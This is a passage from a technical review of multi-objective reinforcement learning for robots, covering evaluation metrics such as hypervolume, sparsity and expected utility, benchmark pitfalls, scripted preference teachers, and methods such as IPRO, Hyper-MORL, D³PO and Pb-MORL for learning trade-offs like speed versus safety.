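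Rescaling removes the dependence on units, but it can stop the two ends of the front from adding to the score. In the running example, A becomes (1, 0) and C becomes (0, 1), so each dominates a region with no area. A and C together score zero, and B alone scores as much as the whole front, even though every user who judges by a weighted sum prefers A or C to B. The problem is smaller on a front with many points, where the two ends matter less.

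A set can also have a high hypervolume and still cover the front badly. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) compared three algorithms on simulated robots. On the half-cheetah, a running robot, the paper's own algorithm reached 94% of the best hypervolume. But it gave nearly the same behaviour for many different weights, and clearly different behaviours for two similar weights. Raw hypervolumes also mean little when compared across tasks. Measured from zero, those in the paper ranged from about 30,000 for a swimming robot to 36 billion for a hopping robot with three objectives.

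### Sparsity and expected utility

*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies on the front, and lower is better. With the n policies sorted by score on each objective, it is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbours over all objectives, divided by n − 1. For A, B and C, the speed scores are 10, 4 and 1, so the gaps are 6 and 3 and their squares sum to 45. Safety also gives 45, so the sparsity is (45 + 45) / 2 = 45. Without B, the only gap on each objective is 9, and the sparsity rises to (81 + 81) / 1 = 162.

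Two nearly identical policies have a sparsity close to zero, however bad they are, and a single policy has no sparsity. Adikari and colleagues therefore advise reading sparsity together with hypervolume. Researchers also need to remove dominated policies before calculating sparsity. Leaving D in the set would lower the sparsity to about 27, which would look like an improvement even though D is useless.

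*Expected utility* starts from the users instead of the geometry. It assumes that each user has a weight vector w and picks the policy that is best for those weights, then averages over users:

expected utility = average over w of [max over policies π in the set of w · v(π)],

where v(π) is the policy's vector of average returns. With a weight of w on speed, a user gets 1 + 9w from A or 10 − 9w from C, whichever is larger. If all weights are equally common, the average is 7.75. With A alone it is 5.5.

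The table compares several sets of behaviours. The last two columns give the best value available in each set to a user who weights speed at 0.6 and safety at 0.4, and to a user who reverses those weights.

| Set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Sparsity | Expected utility | Best for (0.6, 0.4) | Best for (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | 5.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| B | 16 | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
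| A, C | 19 | 162 | 7.75 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| A, B, C | 28 | 45 | 7.75 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| A, B, C, D | 28 | 45 (without D) | 7.75 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Adding B to A and C raises the hypervolume by almost half but leaves the expected utility unchanged, because B is not the best choice under any weighted sum. If users judge by weighted sums, B adds nothing for them, and expected utility is the better measure. If a user instead judges by the worse of the two scores, A and C each score 1 and B scores 4, so adding B should raise the set's score. A researcher could also average over such users, but would need to specify their utility functions in advance. Teoh and colleagues consider this often infeasible for benchmark tasks, so they mainly use hypervolume.

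Expected utility also depends on which weights the researcher assumes are common. If every real user puts at least 0.6 on speed, C is useless to them, even though it contributes as much as A to the uniform average.

Adding D, or even hundreds of other dominated policies, changes none of the scores in the table if the researcher leaves them out of the sparsity calculation. Near-copies of A, B and C would barely change the hypervolume or the expected utility, but they would make the sparsity look much better, because they increase n while adding almost nothing to the squared gaps. With 100 near-copies, the sparsity would fall from 45 to below 1. A large set takes more memory and makes choosing a policy harder, but these measures don't penalise size.

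### Comparing a set with a single policy

The last two columns of the table show the *best-in-set return*, the return a particular user would get from the policy in the set that suits them best. Expected utility is the average of this return over users.

Best-in-set scoring inherently favours sets over single policies. Adding a policy can raise a user's best return but never lower it, so a set of six scores at least as well for every user as any of its members. A single policy has to serve all users with the same behaviour. In the table, both users get 6.4 when A and C are available, but one gets only 4.6 with A alone. Users benefit from this difference if they can choose their own policy, but it does not show that the method that produced the set learned better rewards or trained its policies more effectively.

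Luck can add to a set's advantage over a single policy. Suppose six policies are equally good, and their measured returns vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher measures each policy once, the highest result will be about 13 points above the true value on average. A single policy measured once has no such bias. The researcher can avoid this bias by using one batch of runs to choose a policy for each user and a fresh batch to score it.

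Adikari and colleagues use best-in-set scoring for their method, LEMUR, which trains six policies. For each of the two teachers, they record the highest true return among the latest nine training episodes. They score every method this way, so luck inflates all the results, but only a method with several policies can use a different one for each teacher. Four of their five baselines train a single policy. The fifth, an earlier preference-based method called PbMORL, also trains six, and this is the only comparison they describe as matched.

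A fair control would train each policy separately. If the new method produces six policies, the researcher would choose six weight vectors, run a standard single-reward algorithm on each weighted sum, and score both sets of policies by the same rule. The six runs together should use no more human answers, simulation steps or computing time than the new method. If the new method still scores higher, training the policies together has helped.

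This control uses separate rewards for the objectives, so it cannot show whether learning them was worthwhile. To test that, a researcher could train a method that learns one overall reward six times, from different random starting points, and let each user pick the best result. Any remaining gap would not come merely from having six attempts.

Algorithms are hard to compare on equal budgets because the same number of training steps can take much longer for one than for another. Shu and colleagues scored the same number of policies from each of their three algorithms, 200 for two objectives and 420 for three. On the humanoid robot, however, two of the algorithms trained for 120 million simulation steps and the third for only 10 million. The third took about four days, while the others took less than one. Training it for as many steps as the others would have taken about 40 days, and limiting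 it to the same time would have reduced its steps further. The number of steps matters more when training happens on a real robot, where every step takes time and causes wear, whereas in a simulator computing time is usually scarcer.

### Tests with walking robots

Most multi-objective tests in robotics involve robots that walk, run, hop or swim in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Shu and colleagues list seven of these tasks from a suite published in 2020. They range from a swimmer whose policy receives 8 numbers and outputs 2 to a humanoid that receives 376 and outputs 17. Six tasks have two objectives and one has three. A typical pair is forward speed and low energy use.

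Hayes and colleagues' list of benchmarks records the true Pareto fronts of these tasks as unknown, so a method that beats its rivals may still be far from the best possible trade-offs. Teoh and colleagues suggest approximating the front by training specialist algorithms on each version of a task, pooling their results and keeping the points that no other point dominates. The accuracy of this approximation depends on how well the specialists perform.

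MO-Gymnasium, a software library from 2023, gives such tasks a common interface, and a companion library called MORL-Baselines supplies standard algorithms. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that comparative studies had been scarce because there was no shared software. Tasks with the same name can still differ between suites. The ant, a four-legged robot, has two objectives in the 2020 suite, but *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three for the MO-Gymnasium version. Hypervolume is an area for two objectives and a volume for three, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

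Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, MORL-Generalization, varies the starting states and physics of the MO-Gymnasium tasks. Their main score is the ratio of a policy set's rescaled hypervolume to that of the best front for the same conditions, so a perfect score is 1. The leading algorithms generalised poorly. Adikari and colleagues took three of their four test environments from this benchmark: a hopping robot, a half-cheetah and a lunar lander.

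A newer suite, *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026), makes the fair control described above faster to run by performing thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor. The paper's algorithm trained 26 to 271 times faster than an older method that used ordinary processors, and it reached larger hypervolumes. The suite also includes a model of a real humanoid robot, BRUCE, with six objectives that include smoothness, efficiency and arm swinging. Finding an approximate Pareto set for BRUCE took about two hours.

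### Tests with robot arms

Preference-learning researchers often test robot arms on Meta-World, which has 50 tasks, each with a single reward. Its standard score is the average success rate, which doesn't distinguish between slamming a drawer and closing it gently. Robomimic, a suite of arm tasks with recorded human demonstrations, is also scored on success.

Comparisons between papers have been misleading even when each task has only one reward. Meta-World's original reward for picking up an object and placing it gives around 1,200 points per step for success, while the rewritten version gives 10. McLean and colleagues found that researchers had been comparing results across the two versions. In one published table, an algorithm called PaCo succeeded 85.4% of the time on a set of ten tasks, compared with 71.8% for another called soft modularisation. When McLean and colleagues tested both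 algorithms under the same reward, soft modularisation did better with either version. It succeeded 71.4% of the time to PaCo's 26.2% with the original reward, and 84.9% to 73.6% with the rewritten one.

The 2025 release of Meta-World keeps both rewards, and Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, part of the suite's documentation, explains how to select one. The "v3" at the end of task names in this release refers to the release, not to a third reward. EnvPool's *MetaWorld* describes a C++ port of version 3.0.0 with the same 39 inputs and four outputs.

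A researcher who wants to study trade-offs in Meta-World has to add the missing objectives. Adikari and colleagues add a penalty for effort to the drawer task, while *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trades off safety against speed. Each addition requires choosing what to measure and on what scale. In the drawer task, each of the four action numbers lies between −1 and 1, so the effort penalty is at most 0.4 per step, whereas the rewritten Meta-World reward goes up to 10. A team that made the penalty ten times larger, or penalised contact force instead, would get a different front for the same drawer task, and its hypervolume could not be compared with Adikari and colleagues'.

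An added objective can also give a useless policy a good score. An arm that never moves has a perfect effort score, so it is Pareto-optimal even though the drawer stays open. Janwani and colleagues also mention the extreme end of a front, where energy-efficient policies stand completely still. One of Adikari and colleagues' single-policy baselines did not succeed at the drawer task, yet its average hypervolume was 2.9 million, compared with 2.4 million for LEMUR and 3.0 million for PbMORL. The results varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of over 2 million for both the baseline and PbMORL. Hypervolumes for arm tasks should therefore be reported with success rates.

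### Scripted teachers

Most experiments on learning from preferences replace the person with a scripted teacher, which answers instantly and costs almost nothing. The teacher's answers are based on a reward function that is hidden from the learner but known to the researcher, who can therefore also measure how well the trained policy scores on it. This is impossible with a real person, whose preferences are unknown.

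The simplest scripted teacher always chooses the segment with the higher total reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and built a benchmark with less reliable teachers. For each pair of segments, their program follows these steps:

1. If both segments have a total reward below a threshold, the teacher skips the question and the program discards the pair.
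2. If the totals differ by less than another threshold, the teacher calls the segments equally good.
3. Otherwise, the teacher chooses one with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry model.
4. With probability ε, the program flips the answer to imitate a slip.

In step 3, the program multiplies the difference in total reward by a number β, which sets how reliable the teacher is, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows, the probability that the teacher picks the segment with more reward approaches 1. For the smooth and jerky drawer clips, increasing β from 1 to 5 raises the chance of picking the smooth one from 73% to over 99%. Since β multiplies the difference in reward, a teacher with the same β is more reliable on a task with larger rewards.

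To imitate short-sightedness, the program gives less weight to the earlier parts of a segment when it adds up the rewards:

R = Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ,

where H is the segment's length and rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a step that comes ten steps before the end counts only 35% as much as the last one. The teacher therefore judges mostly by how the segment ends.

B-Pref has six standard teachers. One is perfect, and the other five each have one flaw: random choice with β = 1, mistakes on 10% of answers, skipping, ties or short-sightedness. Testing the flaws separately shows which ones harm learning. The benchmark covers two walking tasks and two Meta-World robot-arm tasks (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). The score is the success rate for the arm tasks and, for the walking tasks, the average true return divided by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

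Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn a single reward, an updated version of Christiano's method and PEBBLE. PEBBLE explores before collecting any preferences and recalculates the rewards of old experience so that it can be reused. Both algorithms did fairly well with teachers who answered perfectly, skipped questions or called ties, but often did badly when the teacher chose randomly or made mistakes. On a four-legged walking task, skips and ties even led to better results than perfect answers. Wrong answers were more harmful than missing ones, so testing a method only with perfect teachers can make it look more dependable than it is.

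These scripted teachers still leave out much of what makes people difficult to learn from. Each has one fixed hidden reward, so they don't represent people who change their minds or disagree with one another. Their answers are based on the exact reward for every step, while a person watching a video cannot see motor torque or contact force. The mistake-prone teacher errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. The scripts also don't simulate fatigue, so experiments can use unrealistically many questions. By default, Adikari and colleagues' scripted teachers answer 3,900 questions each on the half-cheetah. In the same study's small test with people, each person answered 200 questions in just under half an hour. At that pace, 3,900 would take nearly ten hours.

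In B-Pref, a scripted teacher skips a comparison only when both segments are poor, never because one is faster and the other safer. If the teacher gives speed and safety equal weight, a run of A and a run of C are both worth 5.5, so it reports a tie, or skips if its threshold is above 5.5. A person might instead feel unable to rank the two, and B-Pref has no teacher that behaves this way.

Multi-objective experiments usually extend the same approach by giving each scripted teacher its own weights, as in the drawer experiment. LEMUR also models rewards as weighted sums, so the teachers fit its assumptions exactly. Good results with them show that the method can recover preferences of this form, but give little evidence of how well it works for people who want a balance between objectives, set a minimum level of safety, or judge by something the simulator does not record.

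## How does a robot learn a whole set of trade-offs when the objectives are given?

When a programmer has already written a separate reward for each objective, such as speed and safety, the robot has to learn behaviour that covers the range of possible trade-offs. Researchers can train many separate policies, one policy that takes the weights on the objectives as an input, or a network that generates policies. They can also solve a series of problems that each set a minimum score on every objective.

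Most of these methods use weighted sums, so they can miss parts of the Pareto front. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, define the *convex coverage set* as the part of the Pareto front that is best for at least one choice of weights. In the running example, policies A, B and C have speed and safety scores of (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10), so the convex coverage set contains A and C but not B. This set is enough for users who judge by weighted sums, but someone who wants balance in every run may need B.

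### Many policies, each with its own weights

The simplest design divides the problem into single-reward problems. The programmer picks several weight vectors, such as (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and so on to (0, 1), trains one policy on each weighted sum, and discards any policy that another one dominates. This is called decomposition, which is what the "D" in the name of the MORL/D framework stands for.

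Prediction-guided MORL, a method from 2020, directs the training towards promising policies. As Shu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm keeps a population of policies and repeats three steps:

1. A prediction model selects which policies to train next.
2. Reinforcement learning improves each selected policy on a weighted sum of the objectives.
3. An archive stores every policy that no other policy dominates.

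The archive can become very large. On a hopping robot with three objectives, it held more than 1,000 neural networks. The number of policies needed grows exponentially with the number of objectives. For example, if the weights change in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Even then, a user's preferred trade-off may fall between two of the stored policies.

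### One policy that takes the weights as an input

A *weight-conditioned* policy takes the weights as input along with the robot's state, so a user can change the robot's behaviour by changing the weights, without retraining the policy. Yang and colleagues' *envelope Q-learning* trains one network for all weights. It builds on Q-learning, in which a network predicts the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the algorithm moves that prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

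In the envelope version, the network also receives the weights w and predicts a vector Q(s, a, w), with one return per objective. Its target is

target = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*),

where r is the reward vector, s′ is the next state, and a\* and w\* are the action and weights that maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over all actions a′ and all weights w′. Simpler methods search only over actions and keep w′ equal to w.

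The wider search lets the algorithm reuse what it has learned under one set of weights for another. Suppose the user's weights are (0.6, 0.4). For these weights, the network has so far found only a continuation with returns of (4, 4), which is worth 4 to the user. For weights of (0.9, 0.1), it has already found one with returns of (10, 1). The simpler update would use the first continuation. The envelope update uses the second, because it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 to this user, so the network doesn't have to discover fast behaviour a second time.

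The algorithm can also replay each recorded step with many randomly chosen weights, because the recorded state, action, reward vector and next state stay the same if the user's weights change. If the record contained only a combined reward, the algorithm would need the separate rewards to recalculate it for other weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update leads to the best achievable weighted return for every choice of weights. In practice, a neural network only approximates the update, and the search covers only a sample of weights. The method also needs a finite list of actions, so it suits the games and dialogue tasks in their experiments better than a robot arm, which moves continuously. PD-MORL, a later method that also puts the weights into the Q-learning equation, works with continuous actions.

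### A network that generates policies

Hyper-MORL, the method of Shu and colleagues, uses a *hypernetwork*, which is a network whose output is the parameters of another network. The user enters the weights w, and the hypernetwork produces a complete policy with parameters

θ(w) = M f(w) + b.

Here f is a neural network that turns the weights into 10 numbers, M is a matrix that turns those numbers into changes to the policy's parameters, and b is a shared starting policy. For a walking robot whose policy has 11,150 parameters, M and b together contain as many numbers as 11 policies, but with f they can generate a policy for any weights.

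Training has a warm-up stage and a main stage:

1. Set M to zero, so that all weights produce the same policy b.
2. For the first 15% of the simulation steps, train b with equal weights on all objectives.
3. Reset the amount of randomness in b's actions. By this point b acts almost deterministically and would explore too little.
4. Sample six weight vectors, or 15 if there are three objectives. Generate a policy for each and run it once in the simulator.
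5. Work out how each policy's parameters should change to increase its own weighted return. Translate these changes into changes to M, f and b, average them, and update the hypernetwork.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the simulation steps run out.

The warm-up raised the hypervolume by more than 40% on the swimming robot and the humanoid. On the other five tasks it changed the hypervolume by less than 10%, and sometimes lowered it.

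Shu and colleagues compared Hyper-MORL with prediction-guided MORL and PD-MORL on seven simulated robots. Hyper-MORL had the largest hypervolume on four, including the ant, where it beat prediction-guided MORL by 29%. Prediction-guided MORL was best on the humanoid, by about 9%, and PD-MORL was best on the swimmer and the half-cheetah. PD-MORL's poor results on the hoppers and the humanoid are hard to interpret because it trained for far fewer steps.

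The experiments also suggest why one adjustable network can replace hundreds of separate ones. On the ant, Hyper-MORL still beat prediction-guided MORL when f produced only one number instead of 10, which puts the policies for all the ant's trade-offs on a single line in the space of policy parameters. Prediction-guided MORL had instead found several disconnected families of policies, and its developers took this as evidence that no single continuous family could represent the trade-offs well.

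### Searching the front with minimum scores

Weighted sums cannot find B if the robot must act deterministically. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO). IPRO repeatedly checks whether any policy exceeds a given minimum on every objective, and uses each result to rule out part of the space of scores.

In the running example, the search goes as follows:

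1. Maximise each objective alone. This finds A and C. Any other Pareto-optimal policy must score between 1 and 10 on both objectives.
2. Look for a policy that scores above 1 on both speed and safety. This finds B, at (4, 4). Because the search returns only policies that nothing beats on both objectives at once, no policy can score above 4 on both.
3. Look for a policy with speed above 4 and safety above 1. There is none, so rule out that region.
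4. Look for a policy with speed above 1 and safety above 4. There is none here either, so the search is complete.

After each step, IPRO can calculate how far any undiscovered policy could be from those already found. This gap is at most 9 points on one objective after step 1, at most 3 once the search finds B, and zero at the end. A user can therefore stop early and know how much the search might have missed, which is not possible with any of the previous designs.

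If the user accepts a tolerance τ, IPRO is guaranteed to finish after a limited number of searches. With n objectives that each span k steps of size τ, the maximum is kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ. If each objective has a range of 9 points and the tolerance is 1, the maximum is 17 searches for two objectives, 217 for three and 2,465 for four.

Each search is a reinforcement learning problem. One way to solve it is to maximise the sum of the returns subject to the minimum scores. In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues instead maximise a version of the Chebyshev rule, which rewards a policy for how far its worst objective exceeds its minimum. They give the policy a memory of the rewards it has accumulated, because a deterministic policy with memory can alternate between objectives.

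The guarantee assumes that every search gives the right answer. A neural network may fail to find a policy that exists, and IPRO would then wrongly rule out a region. If a later search finds a policy that contradicts an earlier answer, IPRO corrects that answer, but it cannot detect a mistake that no later search contradicts.

Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO on a submarine game whose Pareto front curves inward in places. IPRO consistently found the complete front with two of the three learning algorithms they tried, while envelope Q-learning and another weighted-sum method missed parts of it. On a mining game designed to suit weighted sums, the two weighted-sum methods came closest to the full front.

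### Filling gaps with a single policy

The weighted sum makes the robot jump from C to A with nothing in between. Shu and colleagues blame this limitation for Hyper-MORL's poor coverage on the half-cheetah. If the robot may act randomly, another way to fill gaps is to keep one weight-conditioned policy but replace the weighted sum.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smoothed Chebyshev rule to learn a *Pareto coverage set*, a set of policies whose scores cover the whole Pareto front. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that under this rule each choice of positive weights leads to exactly one point on the front, and that every point on the front is reachable. As long as no weight gets too close to zero, small changes in the weights lead to small changes in the scores.

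The algorithm handles the non-linear rule by solving a series of weighted-sum problems. In each round, it gives more weight to the objective that is further behind. If the user wants an equal balance but the robot acts like A, speed has no shortfall and safety is short by 9. With a smoothing setting of 1, the next round puts about 99% of the weight on safety. A penalty for moving far from the previous policy stops the robot from switching entirely to C. The rounds converge on the even mixture of A and C.

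Across eight tasks with a finite list of actions, the method had the best average hypervolume rank of six methods, at 1.75 against 3.00 for the runner-up. Its lead in expected utility, with a rank of 3.12 against 3.38, was too small to be conclusive. For eight simulated robots with continuous actions, the full update was hard to run stably, so Kubo and colleagues used a partial version. Among methods that learn without a model of the physics, this version tied with COLA for first on hypervolume and came a close second on expected utility.

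The theory concerns average scores, so a user who needs a moderate result in every run would still need a policy such as B, which IPRO can find.

### Does flexibility cost performance?

A policy that must respond to every possible weighting might do worse at each one than a policy trained for that weighting alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PCHC* on two tasks with the humanoid robot Unitree G1. The robot trades resistance to pushes against stride length when walking, and against energy use when getting up from the floor.

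Their policy combines the outputs of five smaller networks, called experts. Each expert has a fixed position on a scale between the two objectives, and a bell-shaped curve over that scale sets how much each expert contributes. Changing the user's weights moves the curve towards one end or the other. The weights affect only the two competing objectives. Rewards for basic requirements, such as standing up and moving naturally, count the same whatever weights the user chooses.

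The table gives the results for getting up, averaged over 1,000 simulated robots. HoST is an existing method with one fixed trade-off.

| Weights (energy saving, push resistance) | Average energy (joules) | Stayed upright after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 463 | 62% |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 481 | 68% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 518 | 76% |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 583 | 92% |
| (0, 1) | 666 | 97% |
| HoST | 550 | 69% |

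The policy responds smoothly to the weights. Li and colleagues say that several of their settings dominate HoST, but on these two measures only the equal weighting does. In walking, the average stride ranged from 0.42 to 0.79 metres, and again only the equal weighting beat the baseline on both stride length and stability.

To test whether flexibility reduces performance, which the comparison with an older method could not show, Li and colleagues also trained separate policies with fixed weights and plotted their scores next to those of the flexible policy. They describe the performance as comparable but give no figures, so readers can rule out a large loss but not a small one. Each policy took 12,000 training iterations, so training five fixed policies would take five times as many iterations as training the flexible one.

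Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, trained a weight-conditioned policy for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. In simulation, it fell less often than policies trained separately for following commands, stability or energy efficiency. They then ran it on the real robot without further training. Changing only the weights reduced energy use by up to 30%, position error by up to 39% and the largest body tilt by up to 59%, compared with balanced weights. They ran five trials per setting.

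Results from games are less encouraging. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a weight-conditioned policy with one trained on a single fixed reward. The fixed policy had more than three times the hypervolume of the conditioned one in a team battle game, but in Tetris the conditioned policy led by more than a factor of three. The performance lost to flexibility therefore seems to depend on the task, and the results from humanoid and four-legged robots are a better guide to robotics than those from games.

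### Policies that ignore the weights

The battle game also shows a problem with the scores. The fixed policy could not respond to the user's weights, yet it scored better on both hypervolume and expected utility. Expected utility is calculated as if each user got the best policy in the set, but a user of a weight-conditioned policy gets whatever behaviour their weights produce.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose increasing the weight on an objective and checking whether its return rises. They measure this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that higher weights always go with higher returns. In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the game Snake, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so giving it more weight tended to lower its return.

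Conditioned policies may ignore the weights because one safe, average behaviour does reasonably well for all of them. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) present D³PO, a method that adds a penalty to prevent this. During training, the algorithm compares the robot's action probabilities under two nearby weight vectors, and the penalty is smallest when the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in weights. Without the penalty, the simulated humanoid ended up with a single behaviour. However, the penalty only makes the behaviours different and doesn't check that more weight on safety makes the robot safer.

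Ambadkar and colleagues also argue that most methods combine the objectives too early. Learning algorithms estimate an action's *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than expected. If an action has an advantage of +3 for speed and −3 for safety, equal weights give a total of zero, so the action has no effect on learning. In their experiments, this cancellation removed up to 65% of the total signal. D³PO instead limits the size of the update for each objective separately and then applies the weights. In their tests, hypervolume fell considerably when the objectives were combined early.

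Some cancellation is correct, though. If a user values speed and safety equally, an action that gains 3 on one and loses 3 on the other is no better than expected. Later results also complicate the argument. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated humanoids to walk with five adjustable aspects of style, such as arm swing and step width, and combined the objectives at different stages. In one software framework, combining the rewards at the start gave about three times the hypervolume of the later options. In another, combining them later gave about 25% more.

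In both frameworks, changing the weight on one aspect of style disturbed the others less with later combination. This may matter more than hypervolume to a user who wants to adjust the arm swing without changing the step width.

### Objectives on different scales

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the rewards. In the running example, the best policy under a weighted sum switches from C to A when the weight on speed reaches 0.5. If an engineer records speed in units ten times smaller, A scores (100, 1) and C scores (10, 10), and the switch happens at a weight of about 0.09. A user who enters 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for safety would then get the fast, risky policy.

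IPRO corrects for this by dividing each objective by the range between its lowest and highest scores. Li et al. and Ambadkar et al. rescale the advantages for each objective during training, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate the updates. This usually makes learning more stable, but it changes what the weights mean. A weight of 0.5 no longer refers to a fixed number of seconds or joules, so users have to learn its effect by trying it.

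Negative rewards can cause an error that is harder to notice. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) examines hindsight relabelling, which replaces the weights in stored experience with the trade-off the robot achieved. To obtain valid weights, the standard version sets negative scores to zero. Energy use is normally a penalty, so its score is always negative and its new weight is always zero. The algorithm therefore never trains on relabelled experience that gives energy any weight.

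### The cost in experience

Correcting how this technique treats negative scores removes only part of the harm it causes. Bonin and colleagues tested it in 36 combinations of algorithm and simulated task, and it made results worse in 19 and better in one. When a hopping robot falls over early, for example, the trade-off it achieves bears little relation to the one requested. Repeated relabelling concentrates training on the few trade-offs that the robot happens to produce. Using a mixture of 75% requested weights and 25% achieved weights restored normal performance in 16 of the 19 cases. Envelope Q-learning avoids this problem because it draws new weights at random, so it keeps covering the whole range.

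Training separate policies takes especially large amounts of experience. Ambadkar and colleagues gave every method 5 million simulation steps on each robot. MORL/D reached about a quarter of D³PO's hypervolume on the two-objective hopper and about a tenth on the two-objective ant. Prediction-guided MORL scored zero on the humanoid, but it was the best of three methods in Shu and colleagues' experiment, where it had 120 million steps. The two experiments used different versions of the task, but the contrast suggests that a population method can look much worse than it is when it is trained for few steps.

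Published step counts can also be too low. Ambadkar and colleagues found that the papers on prediction-guided MORL and a newer method, C-MORL, did not count the steps from all the simulators running in parallel, so the true number of steps was six to eight times higher than stated.

IPRO is limited in a different way, because it finds only one new policy per search. Röpke and colleagues reduce the training needed by reusing the same networks for every search and giving them the minimum scores as an extra input. Even so, IPRO needed more experience than methods that learn many trade-offs at once.

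### From walking robots to robot arms

The evidence for these designs comes mainly from walking robots and games. The test closest to manipulation is MO-Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that moves its tip in a plane. Each of its four objectives is to stay close to a different one of four balls arranged in a circle. Röpke and colleagues used it to compare IPRO with envelope Q-learning and two other methods. With the best of its three learning algorithms, IPRO came within 2.8 points of every known Pareto-optimal result, compared with 8.5 for the best rival and 11.4 for envelope Q-learning. With its worst, the gap was 15 points, so the choice of algorithm mattered as much as the design.

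MO-Reacher does not involve grasping, pushing or contact force, which create many of the trade-offs in real manipulation. Adikari and colleagues tried the population design on a task with contact, training six policies to close a drawer. Those policies learned from rewards inferred from comparisons, so their results depend on both the quality of the learned rewards and the search for trade-offs.

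## How can comparisons teach a separate reward for each objective?

An overall choice between two clips doesn't show how they compare on each objective, so a system needs more information about each answer to learn a vector reward. Pb-MORL attaches weights to every question, LEMUR learns a separate reward from each teacher, and FPbRL assumes that the teacher combines the objectives by a known fairness formula. Language models can also do some of the labelling.

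### Stating the weights in the question

Pb-MORL extends Christiano's method by telling the teacher how much each objective should count. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, record two segments, a weight vector w, and an answer that says which segment is better under those weights. The reward model predicts one reward per objective at each step. Let R₁ and R₂ be the vectors of predicted rewards summed over the two segments, with later steps discounted. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

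P(1 ≻ 2 | w) = exp(w · R₁) / (exp(w · R₁) + exp(w · R₂)),

and training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a clip of the robot closing the drawer briskly has total rewards of 3 for speed and 1 for safety, while a clip of it closing the drawer gently has 1 for speed and 2 for safety. With weights of 70% on speed and 30% on safety, the brisk clip is worth 2.4 and the gentle one 1.3, so the model predicts that the teacher will choose the brisk clip 75% of the time. With 20% on speed and 80% on safety, the values are 1.4 and 1.8, and the predicted chance of choosing the brisk clip falls to 40%.

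Varying the weights is what separates the objectives. If every question used equal weights, the answers could show only that the brisk clip's lead on speed and its lead on safety add up to 1. The true leads of 2 and −1 fit this, but so do 1 and 0, or 5 and −4. Questions at 70% speed supply a second equation,

0.7 × (lead on speed) + 0.3 × (lead on safety) = 1.1,

and only 2 and −1 satisfy both. In general, the questions need at least as many independent weight vectors as there are objectives.

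This calculation requires an estimate of how often the teacher would choose each clip. The scripted teacher in Mu and colleagues' experiments never makes a mistake, so it always picks the brisk clip when the weight on speed is above one third and the gentle clip when it is below. The switching point still shows that the brisk clip's lead on speed is twice its deficit on safety. It doesn't show how large either one is, but this doesn't matter because multiplying both rewards by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

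### Could a person answer such a question?

A program that knows the true rewards can easily decide which clip is better at 70% speed and 30% safety, but a person can't, because the percentages mean nothing without units. If the gentle clip takes two seconds longer and halves the contact force, someone has to decide how much force a second is worth before a weight of 0.7 can be applied. A person who could do that would have little need to teach the robot by comparisons. Pb-MORL also requires judgments of the same pair under ten different weight vectors, so the person would have to apply ten different trade-offs.

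Mu and colleagues observe that people can compare behaviours when they focus on one objective, but often can't rank all behaviours overall. Their format allows questions about a single objective. Weights of (1, 0) turn the question into "which clip is faster?" and weights of (0, 1) turn it into "which clip is safer?", both of which most people could answer.

The easier questions give less information. The brisk clip wins on speed and loses on safety however large the two differences are, so error-free answers no longer show that one difference is twice the other. The learned rewards for speed and safety could then have any relative scale, and a user who later entered equal weights might get an arm that optimised almost entirely for speed. Mistakes in real answers would reveal a little about the scale, because people misjudge small differences more often than large ones. But the resulting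 scale would reflect how easily people see a difference rather than how much it matters to them. Users who choose by watching finished behaviours don't need the scale, as long as the training covers a wide range of trade-offs.

### What the theorems guarantee

Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons under stated weights contain enough information to find the Pareto-optimal policies. The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

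- The teacher can compare any two segments, of any length, under any weights.
- The answers are transitive and don't change over time.
- A true vector reward with bounded values lies behind the answers.
- A small change in the weights leaves the best policy the same.

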